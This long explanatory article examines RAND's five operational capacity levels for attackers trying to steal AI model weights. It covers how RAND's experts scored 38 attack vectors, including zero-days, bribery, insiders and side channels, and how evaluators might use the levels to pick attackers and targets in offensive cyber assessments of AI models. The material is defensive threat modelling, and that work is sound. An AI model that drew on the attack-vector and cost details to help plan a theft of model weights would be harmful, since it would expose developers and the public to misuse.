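# RAND's operational capacity levels for attackers of AI model weights, and their use in choosing offensive cyber assessments

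## Why RAND ranked attackers, and what an offensive cyber assessment has to choose

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, published a five-step scale for ranking the operations that might try to steal an advanced AI model. RAND designed the scale to help companies work out what protection they would need against the attackers they want to withstand. Researchers who study whether AI models could help people break into computers have since borrowed it for a rather different purpose.

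### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned to do. A large language model has billions of them. RAND put the largest models of 2024 at terabytes. The weights are stored as ordinary data, so anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model.

Making the weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Those figures are dated, but the argument depends only on the large gap between them. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but this is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief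 might be able to infer it from the weights.

A thief also escapes the owner's controls. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. In 2026, Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, so it banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. None of these controls work on a copy in someone else's hands. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called safeguards "effectively meaningless" on models whose developers publish the weights. The same applies to a stolen model, because the thief also has the weights.

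There are two reasons to guard weights. One is commercial, and is old and obvious. The other is national security, which in 2023 was mostly a concern about future models. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he was worried about future models, which he thought could plausibly matter to national security within two years. By the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress were asking about the issue directly. Alper reported in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Representative Ro Khanna had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in writing for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally.

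Alper noted that few thefts of model weights have come to light. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly reported Chinese companies training their own models on the outputs of American ones, which does not involve stealing the weights. In 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model had permanently leaked. The public record may be missing other thefts, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

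### Why a graded scale

RAND first published an interim report in 2023. The final version, by Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Bradley and Jeff Alstott, covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. They chose weights partly because defenders have a decent chance of protecting them. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. But weights are bulky, and most people who work with a model never need to read them in full, so a company can keep them behind an interface that makes copying hard. The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and asked which attackers could carry out each one.

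RAND's report leaves out some related problems, including misuse of a model through its legitimate interface, where a customer logs in and asks for help with a break-in. An offensive cyber assessment is largely about this kind of misuse.

By the end of 2023, AI companies had begun to publish policies that tied a model's capabilities to safety requirements. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Such policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from. According to RAND, they had not yet set out concrete plans for the security measures this would require. Outsiders had no good way to judge what a company was promising.

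Existing security standards were not much help. General ones, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thought this reasonable for a company that risks only its own money. But organisations can reach very different ideas of what "secure" means, and that becomes a public problem once a theft could hurt people outside the company. RAND saw that developers and policymakers lacked a "shared language", and a ranking of attackers supplies part of one. If a new model can do more harm than the last, both sides can use the ranking to specify which stronger attacker it should withstand.

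RAND's single scale of five levels simplifies the differences between attackers, who vary in money, skill, headcount, infrastructure and the access they already have to the victim. RAND acknowledges this and describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. It also chose not to decide which models need which level of protection, because that depends on what a model can do, whether the capability threatens national security, and whether people can get something comparable elsewhere.

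Companies have adopted RAND's language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades company safety policies, quotes one that promises security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2". SL2 is the second of the five levels of protection that RAND matched to its attackers. The reviewers gave the promise partial credit. They liked that RAND gives figures for the SL2 attacker's staff, time and budget, but objected that it asks only for a system that can "likely" stop that attacker, without giving a probability.

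RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five attacker levels and describes the framework as a tool for working out what an organisation would probably have to do to protect a given insight from an adversary of a given capability. In the 2024 report, too, the user specifies the adversary and the framework helps find the defence.

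### What an offensive cyber assessment is

An offensive cyber assessment is meant to measure how much an AI model adds to someone's ability to attack computers, usually because the developer has promised extra safeguards once the model passes some threshold.

Three terms recur in this work. A kill chain is the sequence of steps an attacker completes, from first reconnaissance to the final effect. Evaluators use it to find the step where a model helps. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about or have not yet mitigated, so named because the defender has had zero days to fix it. Uplift is how much using the AI model improves an attacker's results.

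The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the fullest public survey of methods. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the emerging consensus it reports is a consensus among developers. Three of the methods in the survey matter most for choosing attackers and systems.

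The simplest assessment is the capture-the-flag challenge, which comes from hacking competitions. The model gets a small isolated system with a deliberate weakness and has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that it got in. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical example. The testers used 50 challenges from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report. Forty each tested a single offensive skill, and ten required a long series of steps.

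Challenges like these are easy to repeat and score, but they have known weaknesses. Each challenge specifies exactly what to find, while a real intruder often does not know what to look for. Published solutions may also have been in the model's training data. Results also depend on the harness, the software that lets the model run commands and use tools, and every developer builds its own. The Beam testers used a harness not tuned for security work, so another team might well get a higher score from the same model.

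A cyber range is a more ambitious test, using a simulated network where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The model has to break in, move from machine to machine, gain privileges and reach an objective. Evaluators can make the network resemble a company's, with separate segments and realistic security controls, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that usually no one is defending it. A model whose activity would be easily detected may therefore do as well as one that could stay hidden from a security team.

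In both of these methods the model works alone, while in a controlled trial people use it. Researchers give one group access to the model and another group only what they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. They usually assign people to the groups at random. They then compare how the groups do on the same tasks, and the difference is the uplift. A controlled trial measures uplift more directly than any other method, but it needs human participants and so does not scale the way an automatic test does.

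Reports sometimes mix the two kinds of result. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls its challenge set a meaningful proxy for uplift because the tasks are hard and the model does them on its own. That is an assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. A model that solves a challenge alone might be little use to a beginner who cannot tell good advice from bad, while one that fails alone might still get an experienced intruder past the one step he is stuck on.

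Evaluators can also use methods such as question-and-answer tests of security knowledge and open-ended probing by experts. The Forum recommends combining several sources of evidence, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Two choices hidden in one word

Whatever the method, somebody has to decide who the attacker is and what the attacker is up against. The word "target" can refer to either, so an evaluator who says "we chose a harder target" is ambiguous. In the Forum's report, a target is a system, as in "well-protected targets". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a way to describe attackers when testing models whose weights will be public. Its term "target risk profile" refers to the threat that worries the developer.

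The *attacker profile* is the attacker that an assessment either assumes the model is helping or compares the model with. The *target system* is the defended computer system that the model, or a person using it, has to attack in the assessment.

The thresholds that companies had published by January 2026, which the Frontier Model Forum collected, show how loosely the two hang together:

| Threshold | Attacker profile | Target system |
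|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, for example with an undergraduate-level grasp of offensive security | No particular system |
| Meta, "Cyber 1" | No person; the attack is automated | A corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor login |
| OpenAI, "High" (one of two routes) | No person; the operation is automated from end to end | "Reasonably hardened" targets |
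| Microsoft, "Critical" (one of two routes) | A well-resourced expert | "Hardened" targets |

Amazon fixes the attacker and leaves the system open. Meta does the reverse. The thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind specify neither.

Suppose one team tests whether an amateur using a model can break into a small firm running out-of-date software, and another team tests whether the model can break into a hardened network by itself. Only the amateur gets in. Both the attacker and the target differed between the tests, so the results don't show that the model is more dangerous in an amateur's hands than on its own. The teams could also have tested the amateur against the hardened network and the autonomous model against the small firm. All four tests make sense, but the result of one can't be used in place of the others.

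An assessment that tests a model without a human operator still has to choose an attacker profile. If the model gets through a hardened network unaided, the result is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it matches what a hobbyist could do over a weekend or what a professional team could do in several months.

Developers have not settled either choice. The Forum finds that their frameworks mostly cover low-skilled attackers and generally contain little about advanced persistent threats, the skilled and well-funded groups that might do the most damage. On the system side, it finds limited agreement on what counts as "best practice" in security, and suggests that the industry may need a shared definition of "state of the art".

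RAND's scale seems to settle at least half of the choice, which is whom to test. It describes attackers by their people, time and money, extends up to states, and is already familiar to many people in the field. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it this way, assigning RAND levels to the criminals in its attack scenarios. RAND also paired each level of attacker with a level of protection, but those pairs don't necessarily settle what to test against, because RAND drew them up for companies with one asset to guard. The amateur in the example above is after something else, in a firm that may know nothing about model weights. If a defender can use the scale to decide whom to withstand, can an evaluator also use it to decide whom to test, and against what?

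## How the five operational capacity levels are defined

In the RAND report, Nevo and colleagues define each operational capacity level (OC) by describing an attacking team's size, skill, working time, budget, infrastructure and access to the victim. An operation, meaning one attack effort against one organisation, belongs to a level if it is about as capable as that team or less capable.

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
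|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Amateur attempts | Professional opportunistic efforts | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |
| People | 1 | 1 | 10, or an insider | 100 | 1,000 |
| Skill | Some limited professional expertise in security | Broadly capable in security | Experienced security professionals; an insider has much less expertise | Experience in several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | The same range of professions, years ahead of public knowledge |
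| Time | Several days | Several weeks | Several months | A year | Years |
| Budget ceiling | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million; an insider has much less | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Infrastructure already in place | None | Personal | Major | Vast, plus state resources | State-level, developed over decades, plus state resources |
| Access already in place | None | None | None for an outside group; significant for an insider | Not specified for the victim organisation | State-level, developed over decades |
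| Typical operations | Those of many hobbyists; experienced hackers' completely untargeted attacks | Those of many individual professionals; capable groups' untargeted or low-priority attacks | Those of many famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Those of many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | The few that the most capable states prioritise most |

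From OC4 upwards, the team includes people who gather intelligence from human sources and people who carry out physical operations, as well as hackers. The state resources in the table include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, which a private group can't simply buy with a larger budget.

### How to read a level

The figures for people, time and money are ceilings. Each of RAND's levels covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team described, so OC3 extends up to about ten professionals with $1 million, and many operations in it will be much smaller. An attack by three people with $30,000 is too big for OC2, so it falls in OC3 with attacks that cost over thirty times as much.

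An operation's level is best read as the lowest one whose ceiling the operation does not exceed. Taken literally, the wording would also put a hobbyist's attack in OC5, since a hobbyist is less capable than a thousand specialists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats the maximum as a typical size when it describes a criminal group at about OC2 as having "about 1–3 individuals" and around $10,000.

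The levels are also cumulative by definition. Each includes the capacities of all the levels below it, so a state team at OC4 can do whatever a crime syndicate at OC3 can do. This matters in practice because states use simple methods too. RAND cites a Google Cloud finding that state attackers consistently exploit weak passwords. The rule also helps with the gap in the table, where RAND does not specify what access an OC4 team already has to the victim. Since OC3 includes insiders, an OC4 operation should have at least an insider's capacity, which makes sense for a team with people whose job is to recruit sources.

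If a level's title and definition disagree, the definition applies. RAND offers the titles only as intuitive examples of who might belong at each level. A crime syndicate that spends an afternoon on a mass phishing campaign does not reach OC3 just because the title mentions syndicates. Shortened labels make this mistake more likely. The codebook that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used to sort their workshop notes describes OC5 as "nation-state attacks". That is harmless for sorting notes, but someone who took it as the definition would put most state operations a level too high, since states' standard operations belong at OC4.

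The levels are thresholds on a continuum, so an operation with $11,000 is hardly more dangerous than one with $9,000, even if a boundary falls between them. RAND tells readers to choose the level that "best fits" the operation they have in mind, and then to adjust their defences where the threat differs from the level's assessed capabilities.

### Why the unit is an operation

The same attacker can appear at several levels, because the level depends on the effort put into each victim as well as on skill. Many of the world's best-known criminal groups operate at OC3, but a capable group drops to OC2 when it attacks without choosing a victim, or when the attack is a low priority. An experienced hacker who sends the same attack to everyone and waits to see who falls for it drops to OC1, the same level as hobbyists.

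States show the same spread on a larger scale. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to them. Budget ceilings help explain the difference, since a hundred OC4 operations at the $10 million ceiling would cost $1 billion, which is the ceiling for a single OC5 operation.

The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND, which also cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on them. If the North Korean figure is annual and correct, it would pay for 40 to 80 operations a year at OC4's ceiling, while a single operation at OC5's ceiling would take the whole budget for 15 to 30 months. Most operations presumably cost less than the ceiling, so these figures indicate only rough scale.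 RAND also cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That is consistent with "more than 100" a year, although the total doesn't indicate how large each operation was.

Ranking operations suits defenders because a state uses only part of its capacity against any one of them. Whether a country could break in therefore depends on how badly it wants to. The term "state actor" is also too vague for an evaluator's test plan, because it covers both OC4 and OC5, whose budget ceilings differ by a factor of 100.

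### What the budgets add up to

The increase in resources from one level to the next varies. Budget ceilings grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Headcount stays at one person from OC1 to OC2, which differ in skill, time, money and infrastructure, and then rises tenfold at each step.

Of the three upper levels, OC4 has the least money per person-year. An OC4 team has 100 people for a year and $10 million, which comes to $100,000 per person-year. An OC3 team has ten people for several months. If that means four months, the team puts in about 3.3 person-years and has $300,000 for each. The OC3 team has more money per person-year than the OC4 team as long as "several months" means less than a year. At OC5, a thousand people working for three years would have about $333,000 per person-year.

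RAND's definitions give a total budget "on the specific operation" but do not make clear whether it includes wages. If it does, the OC4 budget of $100,000 per person has to cover a year of an experienced specialist's pay as well as tools, travel and bribes, which looks tight. If it does not, the team has the full $10 million for purchases. The second reading seems more natural, since the definitions list people and time separately from money, and an intelligence agency's staff are already on its payroll. Anyone who converts a level into a total cost has to pick a reading and say which.

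Prices in RAND's list of attack methods illustrate what the budget ceilings allow. A malicious USB cable that gives full remote control of a device costs $180, and a phishing service that can get around multi-factor login costs $400 a month. An amateur at OC1 could buy the cable and two months of the service with $20 left.

Zero-days cost far more, at between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, depending on the platform. The cheapest would use up an OC2 operation's whole budget. The most expensive would cost more than twice what an OC3 operation can spend, and an OC4 operation could afford four of them. RAND thinks the number of zero-days an attacker has matters a great deal, because defences that stop an attacker with two can fail against one with fifty.

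### The cost of an attack and the cost of its tools

A state may not need to pay these prices. Chinese law requires people who find zero-days to disclose them to the state before telling the company that makes the product. RAND expects the Chinese government to have most zero-days reported from China before anyone patches them. Other states build up their own stocks, and a flaw can stay useful for years. RAND estimated in 2017 that the median time before an outsider finds the same flaw is five years.

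This undermines the common practice of judging an attack's difficulty by what it would cost from scratch. RAND's example is the claim that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser. For a well-equipped state, the marginal cost, or what one more attack adds to its spending, is much lower than the full cost of developing and using the capability.

If an agency spends $500,000 on such a tool and uses it against 20 organisations, the average cost is $25,000 per victim, and the twentieth attack requires little more than the operators' time. A criminal group that wanted to make only one of these attacks would still have to spend the full $500,000, half of OC3's budget ceiling. However, each attack gives defenders another chance to discover the flaw, so the agency might prefer to save it for something more important.

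The definitions allow for this by listing infrastructure separately from the budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* similarly distinguishes what an attacker already controls from what the attacker can still acquire. An operation's level depends on both rows of the table. A group with $10 million and nothing else is not an OC4 attacker, because it lacks the vast infrastructure and state resources in the definition. A state operation that requires only $50,000 in new spending may still belong at OC4 if it uses tools and access that took years to build. Sorting operations by new spending alone would rank many state operations far too low.

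### Why insiders share a level with crime syndicates

OC3 covers two very different attackers. One is a group of ten experienced professionals with $1 million, major infrastructure and no existing access to the victim. The other is an insider with legitimate access to the organisation. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, who may have little money and no hacking skill but can already reach sensitive material.

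The two share a level because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, according to RAND. The measures overlap only in part. Prompt software updates do a lot to keep out a syndicate, but an employee with permission to use the system does not need an unpatched flaw. Cutting the number of people who can reach the weights directly limits what insiders can do, and it also helps against outsiders, who can pose as insiders after stealing a login or taking over a work computer. Defending against OC3 requires the measures for both, so RAND's recommended protections for this level cover both.

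RAND places insiders at OC3 because of what it costs the victim to stop them, whereas it ranks other operations by their own resources. It gives no cost figures, so readers have to take the comparison as expert judgement. The grouping is reasonable for a company planning its security budget, but it makes "OC3" ambiguous as a description of an attacker, because a ten-person gang and a resentful researcher need help with quite different things.

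An insider's level also depends heavily on the victim. A senior researcher who tries to copy her employer's model weights is running an OC3 operation. If she has limited security skills and spends a few evenings and a few hundred dollars trying to break into a bank where she knows nobody, the operation is OC1.

### Two invented operations

A freelance security tester decides to steal payroll data from a regional haulage firm. She works alone for three weeks and spends $4,000. She already owns a few servers and some attack software, but has no contacts at the firm. Her operation fits OC2 on every dimension and exceeds OC1 in skill, time, money and infrastructure.

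The second operation is harder to classify. A property developer wants to read a rival's bid before a deadline in four days. He has taken a short course in security testing and works alone, with no infrastructure and nobody inside the rival company. He pays a broker $300,000 for a zero-day in the rival's email software. The operation fits OC1 in headcount, skill, time, infrastructure and access, but its budget is 300 times the OC1 ceiling and falls within OC3.

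If exceeding a single ceiling is enough to move an operation up, the developer is at OC3. That seems too high, because ten experienced professionals with several months and major infrastructure could buy the same zero-day and do far more than he can. OC1 seems too low, because he has a way in that most amateurs couldn't afford. Once inside, though, he may not know how to move from the email server to the files he wants, or how to avoid setting off an alarm.

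The definitions have no formula for trading money against skill, so the level has to be chosen by overall capability and best fit. OC2 is probably closest, though neither this man's budget nor his skill matches it. A company worried about him would then have to adjust, as RAND advises, by preparing for a professional-grade zero-day used by an otherwise amateur attacker. An evaluator using him as an attacker profile would do better to record all the dimensions than to give only the OC number.

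## How RAND estimated what each level can do

RAND defines the five levels by an operation's resources. To estimate what those resources can achieve, RAND asked experts how likely an operation at each level would be to carry out each of the 38 attack vectors. The 190 feasibility scores in the resulting table are all expert judgements, so their value depends on who the experts were, what question they answered and how RAND combined the answers.

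### The experts and the list of attacks

RAND interviewed 32 people. Frontier AI companies, in its usage, are those that build the most advanced models.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Government national security staff who specialise in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
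| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Insider threat experts | 2 |

Eighteen of the 32 experts worked or had worked at frontier AI organisations, which is useful for judging how well such an organisation can defend itself. The six government specialists are more likely to know what states can do, although some of the others may have held similar posts earlier.

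The researchers collected possible attack vectors from published work and from the interviewees. They listed a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in a real attack on a digital system. They also listed a vector without such evidence if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified that real cases existed but had never become public. Several attacks specific to AI qualified under the first exception, and a small number of advanced attacks used by states qualified under the second.

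Readers can't check the testimony RAND accepted, but a list of attacks based only on public cases would leave out the ones that states hide best. RAND had public evidence for the vast majority of the list, and where it had no direct example, it gave a similar one.

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code to recruiting or pressuring people. RAND left out attacks that are less likely to help with theft, such as poisoning a model's training data. It also chose not to organise the list around MITRE ATT&CK, a well-known catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, because it wanted to focus on weights and avoid extra terminology for readers outside the security industry.

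### From opinions to scores

Experts first estimated feasibility on RAND's five-point scale. In later rounds, RAND showed them its tentative scores and asked what looked wrong. It then held in-person workshops where the experts could argue with each other and suggest further changes.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they disagreed with. This was a sensible use of their time, but it leaves unclear whether an expert who skipped a vector agreed with its score or knew nothing about it. Showing people a tentative score can also pull their own estimates towards it.

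Each final score is roughly the rounded average of the experts' opinions. RAND could not calculate an exact mean because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. It describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. The table gives one number per cell, without a range or a count of experts, so readers cannot tell a score that twenty people agreed on from a compromise between three.

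RAND also disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted. Its example is an expert who calls an attack infeasible for a level when several attackers at that level have already carried it out. This rule probably raised scores more often than it lowered them, because a documented attack can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, but a lack of documented attacks can't prove that claim. We also can't infer how often an attack works from several known cases, since they are consistent with a success rate of 5% or 50%.

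### What the scores mean

Each score stands for a range of probabilities:

| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | More than 80% |

The lowest band, a score of 1, covers chances of success from zero to nearly 20%. RAND describes an attack with this score as "likely infeasible", but a company that faced a 19% chance of losing its most valuable asset would not usually call the attack infeasible.

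Four rows from the table that Nevo and colleagues published show how differently feasibility can rise with the attacker's level:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days, found and exploited | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

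RAND estimates that an amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding and using a zero-day, and a lone professional has a 20–40% chance. A crime syndicate's chance is 60–80%, close to the estimate of more than 80% for both levels of state operation.

The second row covers having a supply of zero-days. The syndicate's chance falls to 20–40%, while a standard state operation still has a 60–80% chance. This fits the prices in the previous section, since a syndicate's budget might buy one expensive zero-day but not a stockpile.

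RAND rates bribery as infeasible for both single-person levels but gives OC3 a 60–80% chance of succeeding at it, which is a score of 4. The increase may be partly because the budget ceiling rises from $10,000 at OC2 to $1 million at OC3. OC4 has ten times OC3's budget and people whose job is recruiting sources, but its score is also 4.

Scores for rare events such as military takeover, in which armed forces seize the premises, are better read as rough labels than as calibrated probabilities. Military takeover scores 1 at every level except OC5, where it scores 2. Taken literally, a 2 means that a top-priority state operation has at least a 20% chance of getting closer to a technology company's model weights by military force, which is hard to believe for an average company in peacetime. The experts may have meant only that a few states could do it and might in extreme circumstances.

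### What the experts had to assume

Experts can't judge whether a crime syndicate could carry out an attack until someone specifies the victim and what counts as success. RAND gave the experts a set of definitions during their discussions and printed them beside the table.

The victim is an average technology company with only universally available security, roughly RAND's benchmark for SL1. It uses multi-factor login and commercial security products, updates its software moderately often and has a basic ability to respond to incidents. A company with stronger defences should expect lower scores, but the table does not show how much lower.

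RAND makes an exception for attacks that target a particular defence, and assumes that the victim has that defence. For example, one row covers getting digital access to an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. An average technology company may not have such a network, but the experts had to imagine that it did. The assumed victim therefore changes somewhat from row to row. At OC4, air-gapped networks score 2 and social engineering scores 5, but part of that difference comes from the extra defence assumed in the air-gap row.

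RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if he still needs several other attacks to copy them. For example, exploiting a flaw to run code on an employee's laptop counts if this gets him closer to the weights, but not if the laptop has no useful permissions and offers no route toward them.

A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker has an 80% chance of stealing the weights. Readers also can't multiply scores to get the chance of completing a longer attack, because the estimate for each vector already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks it depends on. For example, expanding illegitimate access scores 5 at OC3, and that score should already reflect the syndicate's ability to gain initial access. Multiplying it by the score for the initial break-in would count the break-in twice.

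Each score also applies to a single operation. An attack with a 10% chance of success scores 1, but if 20 operations at the same level try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. A defender who faces many amateur attackers therefore can't dismiss an attack just because it scores 1 at OC1.

For an attack to count as likely, the victim's systems must have the weakness, and the attacker must be able to exploit it. The attacker must also be willing to do so, given the costs and risks, if stealing the weights requires it. Suppose 90% of companies have a weakness and a state agency could exploit it 90% of the time. If the agency were always willing to try, it would succeed 81% of the time and score 5. If fear of the diplomatic consequences made it willing in only one case in five, it would succeed about 16% of the time and score 1.

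The score alone doesn't distinguish between these reasons. For example, armed break-ins score 1 at OC3, which includes well-resourced terrorist organisations. The experts may have doubted that such a group could reach the weights by force, or that it would want to. A group's willingness can change much faster than its ability, and depends heavily on what it stands to gain.

### Whose chance of success?

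In the definitions beside the table, RAND says each score describes the actor in the level who is most capable of that particular attack, but in the note underneath, it says the score describes "a single arbitrary actor" from the level attacking a single arbitrary target.

The difference matters most at OC3, which contains both crime syndicates and insiders. A syndicate with $1 million can offer a large bribe, but a disgruntled researcher may have no money for one. If the score of 4 for bribery applies to the most capable actor, it applies to someone like the syndicate. The average chance across the level should then be lower, because it includes actors like the researcher.

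One could reconcile the two by picking the kind of attacker best suited to the vector and then estimating the chance for an ordinary operation of that kind, though RAND does not say this explicitly. But the experts received the definitions while they were scoring, so they probably had something closer to "most capable" in mind.

If so, the OC3 column combines the strengths of attackers who may not work together. The high score for finding zero-days comes from the syndicate, while an insider might account for the score of 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems. The combined scores suit a company that wants to be safe from all OC3 attackers, but they exaggerate what any one of them can do.

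### How many attacks are within reach

RAND treats an attack as feasible if it scores above 1, and uses the same cut-off to decide which protections belong at each security level. The first line below counts the attacks in Nevo and colleagues' table that score above 1. The second line counts only those with at least a 60% chance of success.

| Number of attack vectors, out of 38 | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
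|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring 2 or more | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Scoring 4 or 5 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The ten attacks an amateur could carry out depend mostly on the victim's carelessness. They include exploiting outdated software, tricking employees, finding exposed passwords and looking for badly protected copies of sensitive data. Even at OC1, three of them score 3, though none scores higher.

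A lone professional adds five more, each scoring only 2. One is finding individual zero-days, and another is finding flaws in machine learning software. The other three are supply chain attacks, where the intruder tampers with something the victim gets from outside, such as equipment or shared code.

The biggest increase in the first line is at OC3, which adds 14 attacks. Bribery and extortion score 4, and two kinds of physical access score 3. The other ten, including wiretaps and zero-days at scale, score 2, so they are feasible by RAND's definition but more likely to fail than succeed.

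OC4 adds eight. Six of these depend on physical access, people or side channels:

- evading the systems that control entry to a building
- breaking through the physical security built into hardware
- armed break-ins
- getting an agent hired by the victim
- using leverage over the organisation itself
- side-channel attacks, which work out information from signals that a machine gives off, such as electromagnetic emissions

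The other two are exploiting backdoors deliberately built into an access control system, and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it. In the first line, a state therefore differs from a syndicate mainly in its ability to use people and physical force alongside hacking, as the definitions suggest.

By RAND's cut-off, a score above 1, OC5 adds only military takeover to the attacks possible at OC4. Under the stricter test, the number of attacks rises from 18 to 29. The score for getting an agent hired, for example, rises from 3 to 5, and the score for armed break-ins rises from 2 to 4. Mostly, a top-priority operation (OC5) can reliably carry out attacks that a standard state operation (OC4) could already attempt.

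RAND's counts differ slightly from its table. The text lists eight attack vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The table has nine by the same cut-off, because military takeover becomes feasible at OC5. The summary mentions "about a dozen" that are likely infeasible for attackers other than states, which might be a looser estimate of the same thing.

### Where the experts disagreed

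RAND found relatively little variation in views on four categories of ordinary digital attack, which contain 15 of the 38 vectors: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls and getting around the main security system. Opinions varied widely on four other categories, which contain 18 vectors: unusual ways of reaching data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks and human intelligence.

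The experts disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and zero-days at scale. The disagreement about zero-days at scale is surprising, because that item belongs to a category on which the experts mostly agreed. It is also one of the more important estimates, since access to many zero-days is part of what makes a state harder to stop than a syndicate.

The remaining five vectors are specific to AI, and most experts agreed that nobody could be sure about them. The experts disagreed about side channels, where some may have been confident that the attack was practical and others equally confident that it wasn't. RAND also found growing agreement that insiders are a serious risk across many types of attack.

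Across all the vectors, experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Evidence about criminals is easier to find because their victims often notice the attacks and the security industry studies them. Knowledge of state operations is partly secret. RAND reports that even some senior security experts did not know about certain offensive tools or assumed they were infeasible. Two experts may therefore disagree about a state's abilities because one has seen more evidence.

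The best-supported scores are for the 15 ordinary digital vectors at the three lower levels. These make up 45 of the 190 scores, but they include the disputed row on zero-days at scale. The scores for states using physical or human means have the least agreement, although they account for much of the difference between OC3 and the levels above it.

### Reasons to think the scores are too low

RAND warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat. Skilled state groups usually go undiscovered for years, and many of their operations never become public. RAND's examples include states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else found them. RAND therefore assumes that its list is missing some attack vectors. Attackers can also combine vectors in creative ways, and scoring each vector separately does not capture this skill.

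Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights without being noticed. A company has a much harder time protecting them if its own government's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it.

These are good reasons for caution about OC4 and OC5, but they have little bearing on amateurs. Some of them also concern the length of the list more than the scores on it. Parts of the method tend to raise the estimates, such as scoring the most capable actor in each level and rejecting claims of infeasibility when there are known cases. It makes sense for RAND to stress the danger of underestimating attackers, because that could lead to a company's model weights being stolen, while overestimating them wastes money.

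RAND describes the scores as estimates of what was feasible in 2024. It marks seven vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five of the attacks specific to AI. It does not mark the search for zero-days, although AI models might also speed up searching code for flaws.

For a related 2026 RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted a new group of 20 specialists. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part separately. They found several attacks feasible even for OC1, including compromises of the software supply chain. In the 2024 table, tampering with code that the victim builds into its own software scores only 1 at OC1.

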